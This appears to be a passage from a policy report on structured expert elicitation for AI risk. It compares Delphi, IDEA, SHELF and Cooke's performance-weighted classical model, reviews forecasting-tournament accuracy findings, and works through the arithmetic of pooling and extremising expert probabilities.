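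The averages look more precise than the opinions behind them. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% reflects uncertainty about the mean, not the spread of individual answers. Experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of beliefs, not as tested frequencies. A headline in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states more bluntly that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

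The ranking of risks also depended on the question asked. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, but twentieth by the severity ratings of those who claimed expertise in it.

Saeri and colleagues do not report how far opinions moved between rounds, so their results don't show what the second and third rounds added. They filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, which saved time but made keeping the same answer the easiest option. Because 58 people did not finish, a shift in the average could reflect a change in who was answering as well as people changing their minds. A government that commissions a Delphi study should ask for the first and last answers from the same people, and for the spread of answers as well as the average.

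### Splitting a risk into steps

An expert who finds "how much damage will AI-assisted cyberattacks do?" too big to answer may be able to estimate its parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to do this, mainly for the non-profit organisation SaferAI. They first choose a specific scenario, such as criminals extorting money from small companies, and then calculate:

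Expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

In an invented example, 200 groups each launch five attacks a year, 10% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes €2 million in damage, for a total of €200 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the total would rise about fivefold, to roughly €1 billion.

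The chance of success splits further into stages the attacker must complete, such as getting into the network, moving through it and encrypting files. Experts estimate the chance of completing each stage, assuming the attacker has completed the earlier ones. The modellers first use incident records and case studies to set values for a world without useful AI. As a check, they gave one cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three.

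To account for AI, the experts look at tasks from a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems, and answer questions such as "If this is the hardest task an AI can do reliably, how likely is a criminal group with access to it to complete this stage?" The modellers repeat the question for about five tasks of rising difficulty to link test scores to risk. When a new AI system scores higher, they can then update the estimate without starting again.

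*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied IDEA to ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert was asked for 50 estimates, each with a range and a confidence level. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds. For other scenarios, the team tried AI models in place of experts.

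The nine experts differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities, and their disagreement on quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a number of attacks has no such limit. The answers also showed signs of inattention or fatigue. One expert gave a figure one third of the no-AI value, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

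Estimating each part of a risk separately shows a government which disagreement to work on, whereas a single estimate of total damage would hide where experts disagree. If experts agree about the chance that an attack succeeds but not about how many criminals will try, better data on criminals would help more than another test of AI capabilities.

### Whether splitting narrows disagreement or multiplies error

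The nine experts estimated the parts of the risk but did not estimate the total directly, so the study does not show whether splitting the risk brought their estimates closer together. The conditions under which splitting would help can be worked out with arithmetic.

Multiplying probabilities magnifies small differences between experts' estimates. Suppose an attack has ten necessary stages. An expert who gives each stage an 80% chance arrives at 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, for the whole attack, while one who gives each stage 60% arrives at 0.6%. The two seem fairly close on every stage, but their results differ by a factor of nearly 18.

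Errors can also cancel. If one expert's errors on k parts are unrelated and similar in size, the typical error of the product, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows with the square root of k. If they all lean the same way, it grows with k itself. Suppose an expert's direct estimate of the total is typically wrong by a factor of 10. Splitting then improves accuracy only if the typical error on each part is smaller than this:

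| Number of parts | If errors are unrelated | If all errors lean the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | a factor of 3.2 | a factor of 1.8 |
| 10 | a factor of 2.1 | a factor of 1.3 |

If a question is split into four parts with unrelated errors, the estimates of those parts have to meet a fairly easy standard, especially if incident records cover some of them. The standard becomes very hard to meet when there are ten parts and the expert overrates AI in all of them. An expert with a strong general view of AI, as a tool or as an uncontrollable agent, is likely to lean the same way on many parts, so splitting the question may help least with the deepest disagreements.

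Correlations between parameters cause a further problem. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that five parameters have ten possible pairwise correlations and ten parameters have 45. Most current models assume that there are none, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that published work on quantifying AI risk also neglects these correlations.

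Dependence between stages can greatly change the estimate. If ten stages each have an 80% chance of success and are independent, 10.7% of attacks succeed. But if four-fifths of attackers are skilled enough to complete every stage and the rest fail at all of them, 80% succeed. In principle, asking experts for each stage's chance given that the earlier stages succeeded solves this problem, provided that they update on those successes. In the second case, an expert should give the tenth stage close to 100%, because anyone who has got that far is clearly skilled. Murray and colleagues ask the question in this way, but they leave out other connections. For instance, more criminals would probably try an attack if it succeeded more often.

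A detailed model can also miss routes to harm, because it includes only the stages someone has listed. An expert who estimates the overall chance of a break-in may implicitly allow for unlisted methods. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step into smaller ones when data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers achieve it. They also warn that their method probably understates risks of rare but enormous losses, and they do not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as job losses.

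It seems sensible for a panel's organisers to split a risk into a few parts, preferably ones with data, and to ask each expert to estimate both the parts and the total. If the total implied by an expert's estimates of the parts differs from their direct estimate by a factor of ten, the expert should explain why before either figure reaches an official. Organisers could test whether splitting improves accuracy by randomly assigning half of the panel to each method on questions that will be resolved within a year.

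### Time, cost and outlying answers

| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Written feedback only | Discussion between two private estimates | Discussion until the group agrees |
| Typical size | From a dozen to hundreds | One or more small groups | One small group |
| Main cost | Several rounds, with dropouts | Experts' time and a facilitator | A skilled facilitator and a shared workshop |
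| Result | Median or average of the last answers | Average or other formula | One agreed distribution |
| An outlying answer | Stays in the data, but a median hides it | Prompts discussion, then counts in the formula | Counts only as far as it persuades the group |

Delphi costs little per person and needs no common meeting, which suits a large international panel. But it can be slow. The MIT results appeared in June 2026, about nine months after the first round. IDEA's two rounds can be much quicker, but Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert for a single risk model. Much of that time was needed because there were so many estimates to make, so a panel with one urgent question could finish far sooner. A SHELF workshop may take only a day or two once everyone is in the room, but it covers few quantities and depends heavily on the facilitator.

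Outlying answers matter more for AI than for most subjects, because one expert may have seen a test result that the others have not. Delphi protects that expert from pressure, but other participants may skim past a written comment. SHELF lets the expert explain the view in discussion and then asks the group to agree, so a confident majority can still leave an unusual view out of the final distribution. IDEA also includes a discussion, but it keeps each expert's second estimate whether or not anyone was persuaded. This makes it the better choice when a panel is small, the evidence is new and some members know things that others do not.

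## Testing experts and weighting them by accuracy

Delphi and IDEA usually count every expert equally, even though some experts judge their own uncertainty far better than others. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the "classical model", which gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test consists of seed questions, asked alongside the questions a government cares about. The organisers know the answers, or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. European and American regulators used the model for nuclear safety in the 1990s. Others have since applied it to food poisoning, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

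### How the classical model scores an expert

For each question, an expert gives three values. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. For example, an expert asked how many AI incidents a public database will record next month might say 20, 35 and 70. These values create four bins: up to 20, 20 to 35, 35 to 70, and above 70. Over many questions, the true answers should fall in the four bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

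Statistical accuracy measures how well the actual hits match those percentages. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the calculation, which starts with the size of the mismatch:

Mismatch = 2M × Σ s ln(s / p)

Here M is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that landed in a bin, and p is the share that should have landed there. The sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin adds zero. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. It is a p-value, read from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 0 means chance is a poor explanation for the expert's misses.

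Suppose three experts each answer ten seed questions. Expert A's hits are 0, 5, 5 and 0, so the mismatch is 20 × (0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)) = 2.11, and the statistical accuracy is 0.55. Expert B's hits are 2, 3, 3 and 2. Four of B's ten answers fell outside the 90% ranges, when only about one should have, so the mismatch is 6.22 and the statistical accuracy is 0.10. Expert C's hits are 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six of C's answers fell outside the ranges, two more than B's, which lowers the statistical accuracy to 0.002.

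An expert could do well on this measure by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score that rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organisers take the span from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, stretch it to include the true answer if they know it, and add 10% at each end. They then compare the expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over the whole span:

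Information = Σ p ln(p / r)

In this formula, r is the share of the span that a bin covers. If the span runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score. The organisers average each expert's scores over all the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.05 and some invented information scores, the three experts would get these weights:

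| Expert | Hits in the four bins | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 72% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 28% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.004 | 0% |

Expert C would have received less than 1% of the weight even without the cut-off. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) reports that information scores within a panel typically differ by less than a factor of three, while statistical accuracy varies over several orders of magnitude. An expert who is wrong too often therefore cannot make up for it by giving narrow ranges.

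The organisers use the weights to average the experts' distributions into a linear pool. They can fix the cut-off in advance or let the software try every cut-off and keep the one that produces the best-scoring pool. The second option typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. That could be awkward if governments nominated the panel's members, although the other experts' reasons stay on record and their answers still help to set the span. In a study of ice sheets that Hanea and Nane describe, removing one expert with zero weight lowered the pool's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3.

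Expert B passes the cut-off on the ten-question test, although an expert with well-calibrated 90% ranges would miss four or more of the ten answers only about 1.3% of the time. Expert B passes partly because the chi-squared distribution fits poorly with so few questions. Cooke accepts that ten seed questions reveal only large differences between experts. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a study with up to 35 questions of interest.

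### What the validation studies found

Strong evidence shows that experts need testing, even on questions from their own fields. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) examined 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015, and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. In an older set of studies, Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy.

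The differences between experts also seem to come mostly from skill rather than luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, which removes any lasting difference in skill. The gap between good and bad experts was much wider in the real panels than in the shuffled ones. Cooke later repeated the test on 58 studies and estimated that luck alone could explain the differences in a fifth to a quarter of them.

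It is harder to establish whether weighting improves the combined answer. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weighting with equal weighting in the same 33 studies, scoring each by the product of its statistical accuracy and information. Performance weighting scored higher in all but one. But this test was in-sample, meaning it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the result. This favours performance weighting, which gives more weight to the experts who did best on those questions.

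Colson and Cooke therefore also ran a cross-validation. They set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, scored the pool on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten seed questions). Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42.

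However, performance weighting did better in these tests because it gave narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, its average statistical accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. This loss is small, since a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. In the earlier 33 studies, performance weighting's information score was about twice that of equal weighting. A range half as wide may be much more useful to a government choosing the size of an emergency fund, though a government that mainly fears an outcome nobody planned for may prefer the wider range.

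For single best estimates, asking experts for ranges reduced errors more than weighting the experts by accuracy did. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi found that a plain average of the experts' middle values typically had errors 1.46 times as large as those of an equally weighted pool of their full distributions, and 1.65 times as large as those of a performance-weighted pool. Switching from equal to performance weights therefore reduced errors by a factor of only 1.13. Performance weighting helped more when the group included at least one very good expert. In studies where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, its combined score in cross-validation was 2.1 times that of equal weighting, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies.

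In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) applied the classical model to the Great Barrier Reef forecasts they had collected with the IDEA protocol. Only 23 of the 58 participants were statistically accurate. The researchers found that weighting could improve the groups' answers but was not guaranteed to, and they left decision-makers to judge whether the gain justifies the extra work. They also showed that a panel using IDEA can add seed questions without changing its procedure, by converting each expert's range and stated confidence into the three values the model needs.

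### Clemen's criticism and the replies

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each question, and whether the method's advantage holds on new questions.

Under this model, experts can expect the highest weight over many questions if they state what they believe, but they may gain by misreporting on a single question. Expert A, for example, had no hits in the outer bins. A could have moved a hit into an outer bin by giving a range that missed the true answer on one question, which would have raised their statistical accuracy from 0.55 to 0.68. This would be hard to do on purpose, because experts do not know the true answers while taking the test.

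Cooke responds that scoring each question separately has a worse flaw. Suppose an expert gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 tosses of an unfamiliar coin. The expert's Brier score is 0.25 whether heads comes up 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would show that the expert was badly wrong about the coin. The classical model scores the whole set of answers together, so the expert would score worse with 100 heads than with 50.

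To test the method on new questions, Clemen took 14 studies, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in nine of the 14, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised. He responded by splitting the seed questions of 13 larger panels in half and using each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

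Cooke also argued that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and a coin has landed heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and their pool gives tails 50%. If one tails is removed from the record, heads is ahead, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight and the pool gives tails only 32%. The test then scores the pool on the removed tails. Removing a heads has the opposite effect, so the pool always gives the removed result 32% instead of 50%, although neither expert is better than the other.

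Other researchers got mixed results. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they later looked at 40. Colson and Cooke note that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ from those of the standard software. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies and found that performance weighting did better in 45 of them.

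Cooke co-wrote many of the favourable studies, and most of them judge the method by its own scoring formula, which is a reason for some caution. But he has made the data public, and the method's advantage has persisted across several large sets of studies. The evidence supports performance weighting for measurable quantities when the seed questions closely resemble the real ones.

### Whether the method carries over to AI

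The classical model assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions that matter. This is plausible when the seeds concern Salmonella cases in several Dutch provinces and the government wants to know about future cases there, but much less so when the seeds concern next quarter's AI test scores and the government wants to know about a catastrophe by 2050. Hanea and Nane warn that skill may not even carry over between types of question on the same subject. They cite two studies in which experts who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

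The classical model is also hard to apply to many AI questions because it is designed for quantities, such as the number of cyberattacks in a year, while the most contested questions about AI ask for the probability of a single event. Cooke proposed a version for probabilities, but it needs many more seed questions, and few people have used it. A panel could use Brier scores for such questions, but they are almost no help in judging who is right about rare catastrophes.

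The best evidence on whether accuracy carries over comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and later in mixed groups where superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other. They could revise their forecasts after each discussion. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

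By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters and these experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

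The AI questions were an exception to this near-equality. Three of them concerned benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The two groups had given these probabilities to the results that occurred:

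| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four may have happened because language models in general improved faster than people expected. In that case they amount to little more than one test, and the evidence favours the experts by closer to 3 to 1. The classical model also treats seed questions as independent, so ten seed questions about AI benchmarks could make one lucky guess about the pace of progress look like skill.

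The experts' lead on AI may not last either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes two forecasting contests on MATH and MMLU organised by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt. Forecasters underestimated progress in both, but in the second, which covered 2023, experts underestimated it even more. In the XPT, the domain experts were further off than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. The AI and climate experts were different people, but both groups expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on green technology, where it was slow.

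Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast. A panel gets this benefit without seed questions.

Simple formulas also did well. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumes nothing will change, or one that extends the current trend. Even the median forecast did not beat the trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. But trends can break. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, but o3 passed 75% that December. Organisers should still score a trend line alongside the experts, because a panel that cannot beat it on short-term questions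 adds little on those questions.

The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their views on risks up to 2100. The most important result for governments is that the correlations between accuracy and long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting participants by their short-term accuracy would therefore not have moved the panel consistently towards either the worried or the sceptical view.

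Short-term accuracy may still be relevant to long-term judgement. Only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI, and with so few questions, luck affects the scores enough to hide a weak relationship. More questions will resolve in 2030 and allow a better test. For now, a government has no good reason to believe one side's estimate of catastrophic risk just because that side was better at predicting benchmarks.

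### Scoring experts on one another's answers

If nobody will know the outcome for decades, organisers need another way to reward careful work. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for new forecasting tournaments, notes that long-term debates tend to stall because people lack reliable ways to weigh conflicting claims.

One substitute is reciprocal scoring. The organisers split experts into at least two groups and ask each expert to predict the median answer of another group. They score each expert by the squared gap between that prediction and the other group's actual median, which they can calculate as soon as everyone has answered. If experts believe the other group is competent and trying hard to find the truth, their best prediction of its answer is their own best estimate of the truth. Experts then have a reason to research the question carefully, even if it concerns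 the year 2100.

But reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, whether or not the group is right. Suppose an expert has seen a confidential test result and now puts the chance of a disaster at 10%, but knows that the other group has not seen it and will probably say 2%. The expert gets the best score by predicting 2%, so the method gives no reward for sharing the private knowledge that a government most needs to hear. It also rewards mistakes that both groups share. In 2022, an expert predicting what superforecasters would say about the chance of Olympiad gold by mid-2025 would have scored very well by answering about 2%, a forecast that turned out badly wrong.

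Organisers can reduce the problem by having experts share their evidence before predicting, and by asking each expert for their own estimate separately from their prediction of the other group's estimate. The predictions then show how well each side understands the other, which is useful in itself, but they should not determine how much weight an expert gets.

### Seed questions for AI panels

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how close they are to the real subject and by whether they concern the future. The best are predictions in the same field whose answers will be known shortly after the elicitation. Past results in the same field that the experts have not seen, and predictions in a neighbouring field, are second best. Past results in a neighbouring field are a last resort. The questions should also have the same format as the real ones and require judgement rather than memory.

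Several kinds of AI question could meet these standards:

| Possible seed question | When the answer arrives | Why it expires |
|---|---|---|
| What will the next major model score on a named test? | On the model's release | Scores approach the maximum |
| What share of attempts got past a model's safeguards in an unpublished government test? | Already known to the organisers | The results become public, or the developer changes the model |
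| How many break-ins by AI agents will a named database record next quarter? | At the end of the quarter | Reporting rules change |
| How many days will it take outside testers to find a serious flaw in a newly released system? | Within weeks or months | Testers get better tools |

Unpublished test results look especially promising because a government can use them at once. But experts who work for the developer may already know the answers, so organisers would have to excuse them or give them different questions. Questions about break-ins and flaws are closer to actual harm than benchmark scores are, but the answers depend partly on how much people report.

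A seed question stops being useful once its answer is public. The skill it tests can also go out of date. Someone who accurately predicted in 2022 how fast chatbots would improve on school-style exams has not shown insight into how teams of AI agents behave. As a rough rule, organisers might drop results more than a year old and replace most questions every six months. For a study covering several fields, Hanea and Nane advise using a balanced set of seed questions or separate panels. If an AI panel covers cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, and needs 15 current questions for each, replacing them every six months means writing 90 new questions a year.

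That is a lot of work for a part-time panel, so testing makes most sense for questions about the next year or two. The organisers can begin with equal weights and use the seed questions to show members whether their ranges are too narrow. Once they have enough results, they can cross-validate performance weighting on the panel's own answers. Colson and Cooke suggest that a study might keep equal weights if performance weighting does better in-sample but fails this test. For the probability of a catastrophe decades away, equal weights are the safer choice whatever the test shows, because nobody has yet found a short-term score that identifies which experts are right about it.

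## Formulas for combining probabilities

Even when every expert gets equal weight, a panel's combined probability depends on the formula used. Suppose ten members of a panel put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and the other ten put it at 20%. These are the figures that the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptical and worried groups held at the end of their long exchange. The combined probability could be as high as 10.1% or as low as 0.23%.

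### Five formulas and two camps

The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts:

Mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

For the two camps, this gives 10.06%. The median is the middle answer by size, or the midpoint of the two middle answers if the number of experts is even. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the answers at each end, say 10%, and averages the rest. Both limit the influence of one eccentric answer, but with ten members in each camp they also give 10.06%.

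The geometric mean of odds uses odds instead of probabilities:

Odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and 0.12% to odds of about 0.0012. The organisers multiply the odds of all n experts and take the nth root. For two equal camps, this gives √(0.25 × 0.0012), or about 0.0173. Dividing 0.0173 by 1.0173 gives a probability of 1.7%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds leads to the same result, so statisticians also call this method logarithmic pooling.

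Extremising moves a combined probability further from 50%. The organisers choose a factor d greater than 1 and raise the pooled odds to that power:

Extremised odds = (pooled odds)ᵈ

This is the same as multiplying the log odds by d. When d is 1.5, the two camps' odds of 0.0173 become 0.0023, or a probability of 0.23%.

The formulas also respond very differently when one person changes camp:

| Formula | Ten in each camp | One sceptic joins the worried camp | One worried member joins the sceptics |
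|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.1% | 11.1% | 9.1% |
| Trimmed mean (10% off each end) | 10.1% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Median | 10.1% | 20% | 0.12% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| The same, extremised by 1.5 | 0.23% | 0.34% | 0.15% |

The median works well when most answers lie close together. When a panel splits evenly into two distant camps, one member can move the median to either camp's figure, and those figures differ by a factor of 167.

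### When each formula makes sense

The mean gives the right answer if exactly one camp has the correct model of AI risk and nobody can tell which. The risk is then equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, so the overall risk is 10.06%. It then hardly matters how low the sceptics' estimate is. If they lowered it a hundredfold, to 0.0012%, the mean would fall only to 10.00%.

The geometric mean of odds would fall tenfold, from 1.7% to 0.17%. This strong response to a confident low estimate makes sense if the experts estimate the same risk in similar ways and their errors multiply or divide the odds. Suppose the true chance is 1%, and one expert says 10% while another says 0.1%. The mean is 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds is 1.04%, because the two errors almost cancel.

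The geometric mean of odds is dangerous if a very low estimate comes from a bad model. If one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing under a lorry and another gives it one chance in a billion, the combined probability is about 0.003%. Yet few drivers would cross a bridge that a competent engineer thinks may well collapse. A single answer of 0% also makes the combined result 0%, so organisers who use this formula need to set a minimum answer above 0%.

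Disputes about AI risk probably lie between these cases. Much of the disagreement is over rival models of how AI will develop, which favours the mean. But an expert's figure often already includes some chance that the other side is right. A worried expert whose own model gives 25% might report 20% to allow for the sceptics' arguments. Averaging that 20% with the sceptics' figure counts those arguments twice.

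Sometimes no formula can find the right answer from the numbers alone. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) mentions an example from the philosopher Toby Ord. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to players A, B and C, and the highest card wins. A looks at their own card and gives C a 50% chance of winning, which shows that A does not have the king. B also says 50%, so B does not have it either. So C has the king and is certain to win, but all the formulas above give 50%. The players would find the answer if they explained their reasons.

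### When to extremise

The main argument for extremising is that experts often hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from 50%, and each then sees a different, independent clue that multiplies the odds of an event by four. Each now says 80%. Someone who had seen both clues would multiply the odds by 16 and say 94%, but the mean and the geometric mean of odds are both still 80%. Extremising by a factor of 2 gives 94%. If the forecasters had seen the same clue, 80% would already be correct and extremising would make the forecast too high.

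Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give another reason, specific to the arithmetic mean. An expert whose considered view is 2% can err downwards by at most two percentage points, but upwards by many more. Random errors therefore push the average towards 50%. Baron and colleagues say this does not happen with the median or, arguably, with the average of log odds.

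Organisers also have to decide how far to extremise. Sevilla tentatively recommends a factor from a theoretical paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden. This factor approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. Neyman and Roughgarden looked for the method that does best in the worst case, assuming roughly that each additional expert adds less new information than the one before. But they studied estimates of quantities, and Neyman told Sevilla that it was unclear how well the result applied to log odds. He thought that organisers should ultimately base the factor on past results.

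Applied to the two camps, a factor of 1.73 gives 0.09%, which is lower than even the sceptics' figure. This happens because extremising in its usual form moves an estimate away from 50%, although nobody begins by assuming that a catastrophe is as likely as not. Neyman and Roughgarden's method moves the estimate away from a baseline, which need not be 50%:

Extremised log odds = baseline log odds + d × (pooled log odds − baseline log odds)

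One reader of Sevilla's essay argued that the baseline should be close to the probability that the experts shared before they looked at their separate evidence. The choice of baseline makes a large difference for rare events. Suppose two experts both start at 1%, and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 4%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would estimate about 15%. Extremising by a factor of 2 from a baseline of 1% gives that answer, but extremising from 50%, as the usual formula does, gives 0.17%, which is lower than the 1% the experts started with.

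For the two camps, extremising by a factor of 1.5 gives 2.2% if the baseline is 1%, 1.0% if it is 5%, and 0.23% if it is 50%. A panel on AI risk would probably disagree about the baseline too, so it would have to settle part of the dispute before using the formula. Extremising is also hard to justify if the camps differ mainly in their models, since they may be looking at much the same evidence.

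### Consistency when evidence arrives or outcomes merge

Ideally, a formula should give the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after the organisers combine their answers. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Suppose a warning sign appears that both camps consider four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The sceptics move from 0.12% to 0.48%, and the worried camp moves from 20% to 50%. The geometric mean of odds for the new answers is 6.5%, which is also the result of updating the old combined answer of 1.7%.

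The mean does not have this property. The camps' updated probabilities average 25.2%, but updating the old average of 10.06% gives 30.9%. This may be less of a flaw than it seems, because the warning sign is also evidence about which camp to trust. Suppose the sign has an 80% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. The worried camp would then have expected the sign with a probability of 32%, and the sceptics with a probability of about 20%. Because the worried camp predicted the sign better, it should now get 61% of the weight, which raises the mean of the updated probabilities to 30.9%. The inconsistency therefore comes from keeping the weights equal after an event that one camp thought more likely than the other did.

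It also should not matter whether the organisers ask about several outcomes separately or merge them into one. Suppose two experts consider a catastrophe caused by misuse of AI and one caused by loss of control, and treat the two as mutually exclusive:

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Either catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Expert 2 | 1% | 19% | 20% |
| Mean | 5.5% | 14.5% | 20% |
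| Geometric pooling | 3.3% | 14.2% | 17.5% |

With more than two outcomes, geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, including no catastrophe, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here it gives a total risk of 17.5%, although both experts said 20%. It would have given 20% if the organisers had asked only about catastrophe in general. The arithmetic mean always gives the same total risk whether the organisers ask about catastrophe in general or about each type separately.

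When there are three or more possible outcomes, the only fixed-weight formulas that are consistent both for adding up risks and for updating on evidence that everyone interprets in the same way are those that copy one expert. The choice therefore depends partly on the panel's plans. The mean is safer if officials will add up different kinds of risk, while the geometric mean of odds is convenient if the panel expects to update often on such evidence.

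Medians may not add up to 100%. If three experts divide 100% among three outcomes as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each outcome is 30%, so the total is 90%. Extremising can move the combined estimate away from the experts' figure even when they all agree. If every expert says 20%, extremising by 1.5 from a baseline of 50% gives 11%.

### Which formula scores best

On ordinary forecasting questions, the geometric mean of odds has done better than the arithmetic mean of probabilities, and extremising has improved it further. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested these methods on geopolitical forecasts by more than 1,300 experts. The extremised geometric mean of odds had the best Brier scores, and even without extremising it beat the arithmetic mean and the median.

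Sevilla compared formulas on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Formula | More weight on recent forecasts | Equal weight on all forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.138 |

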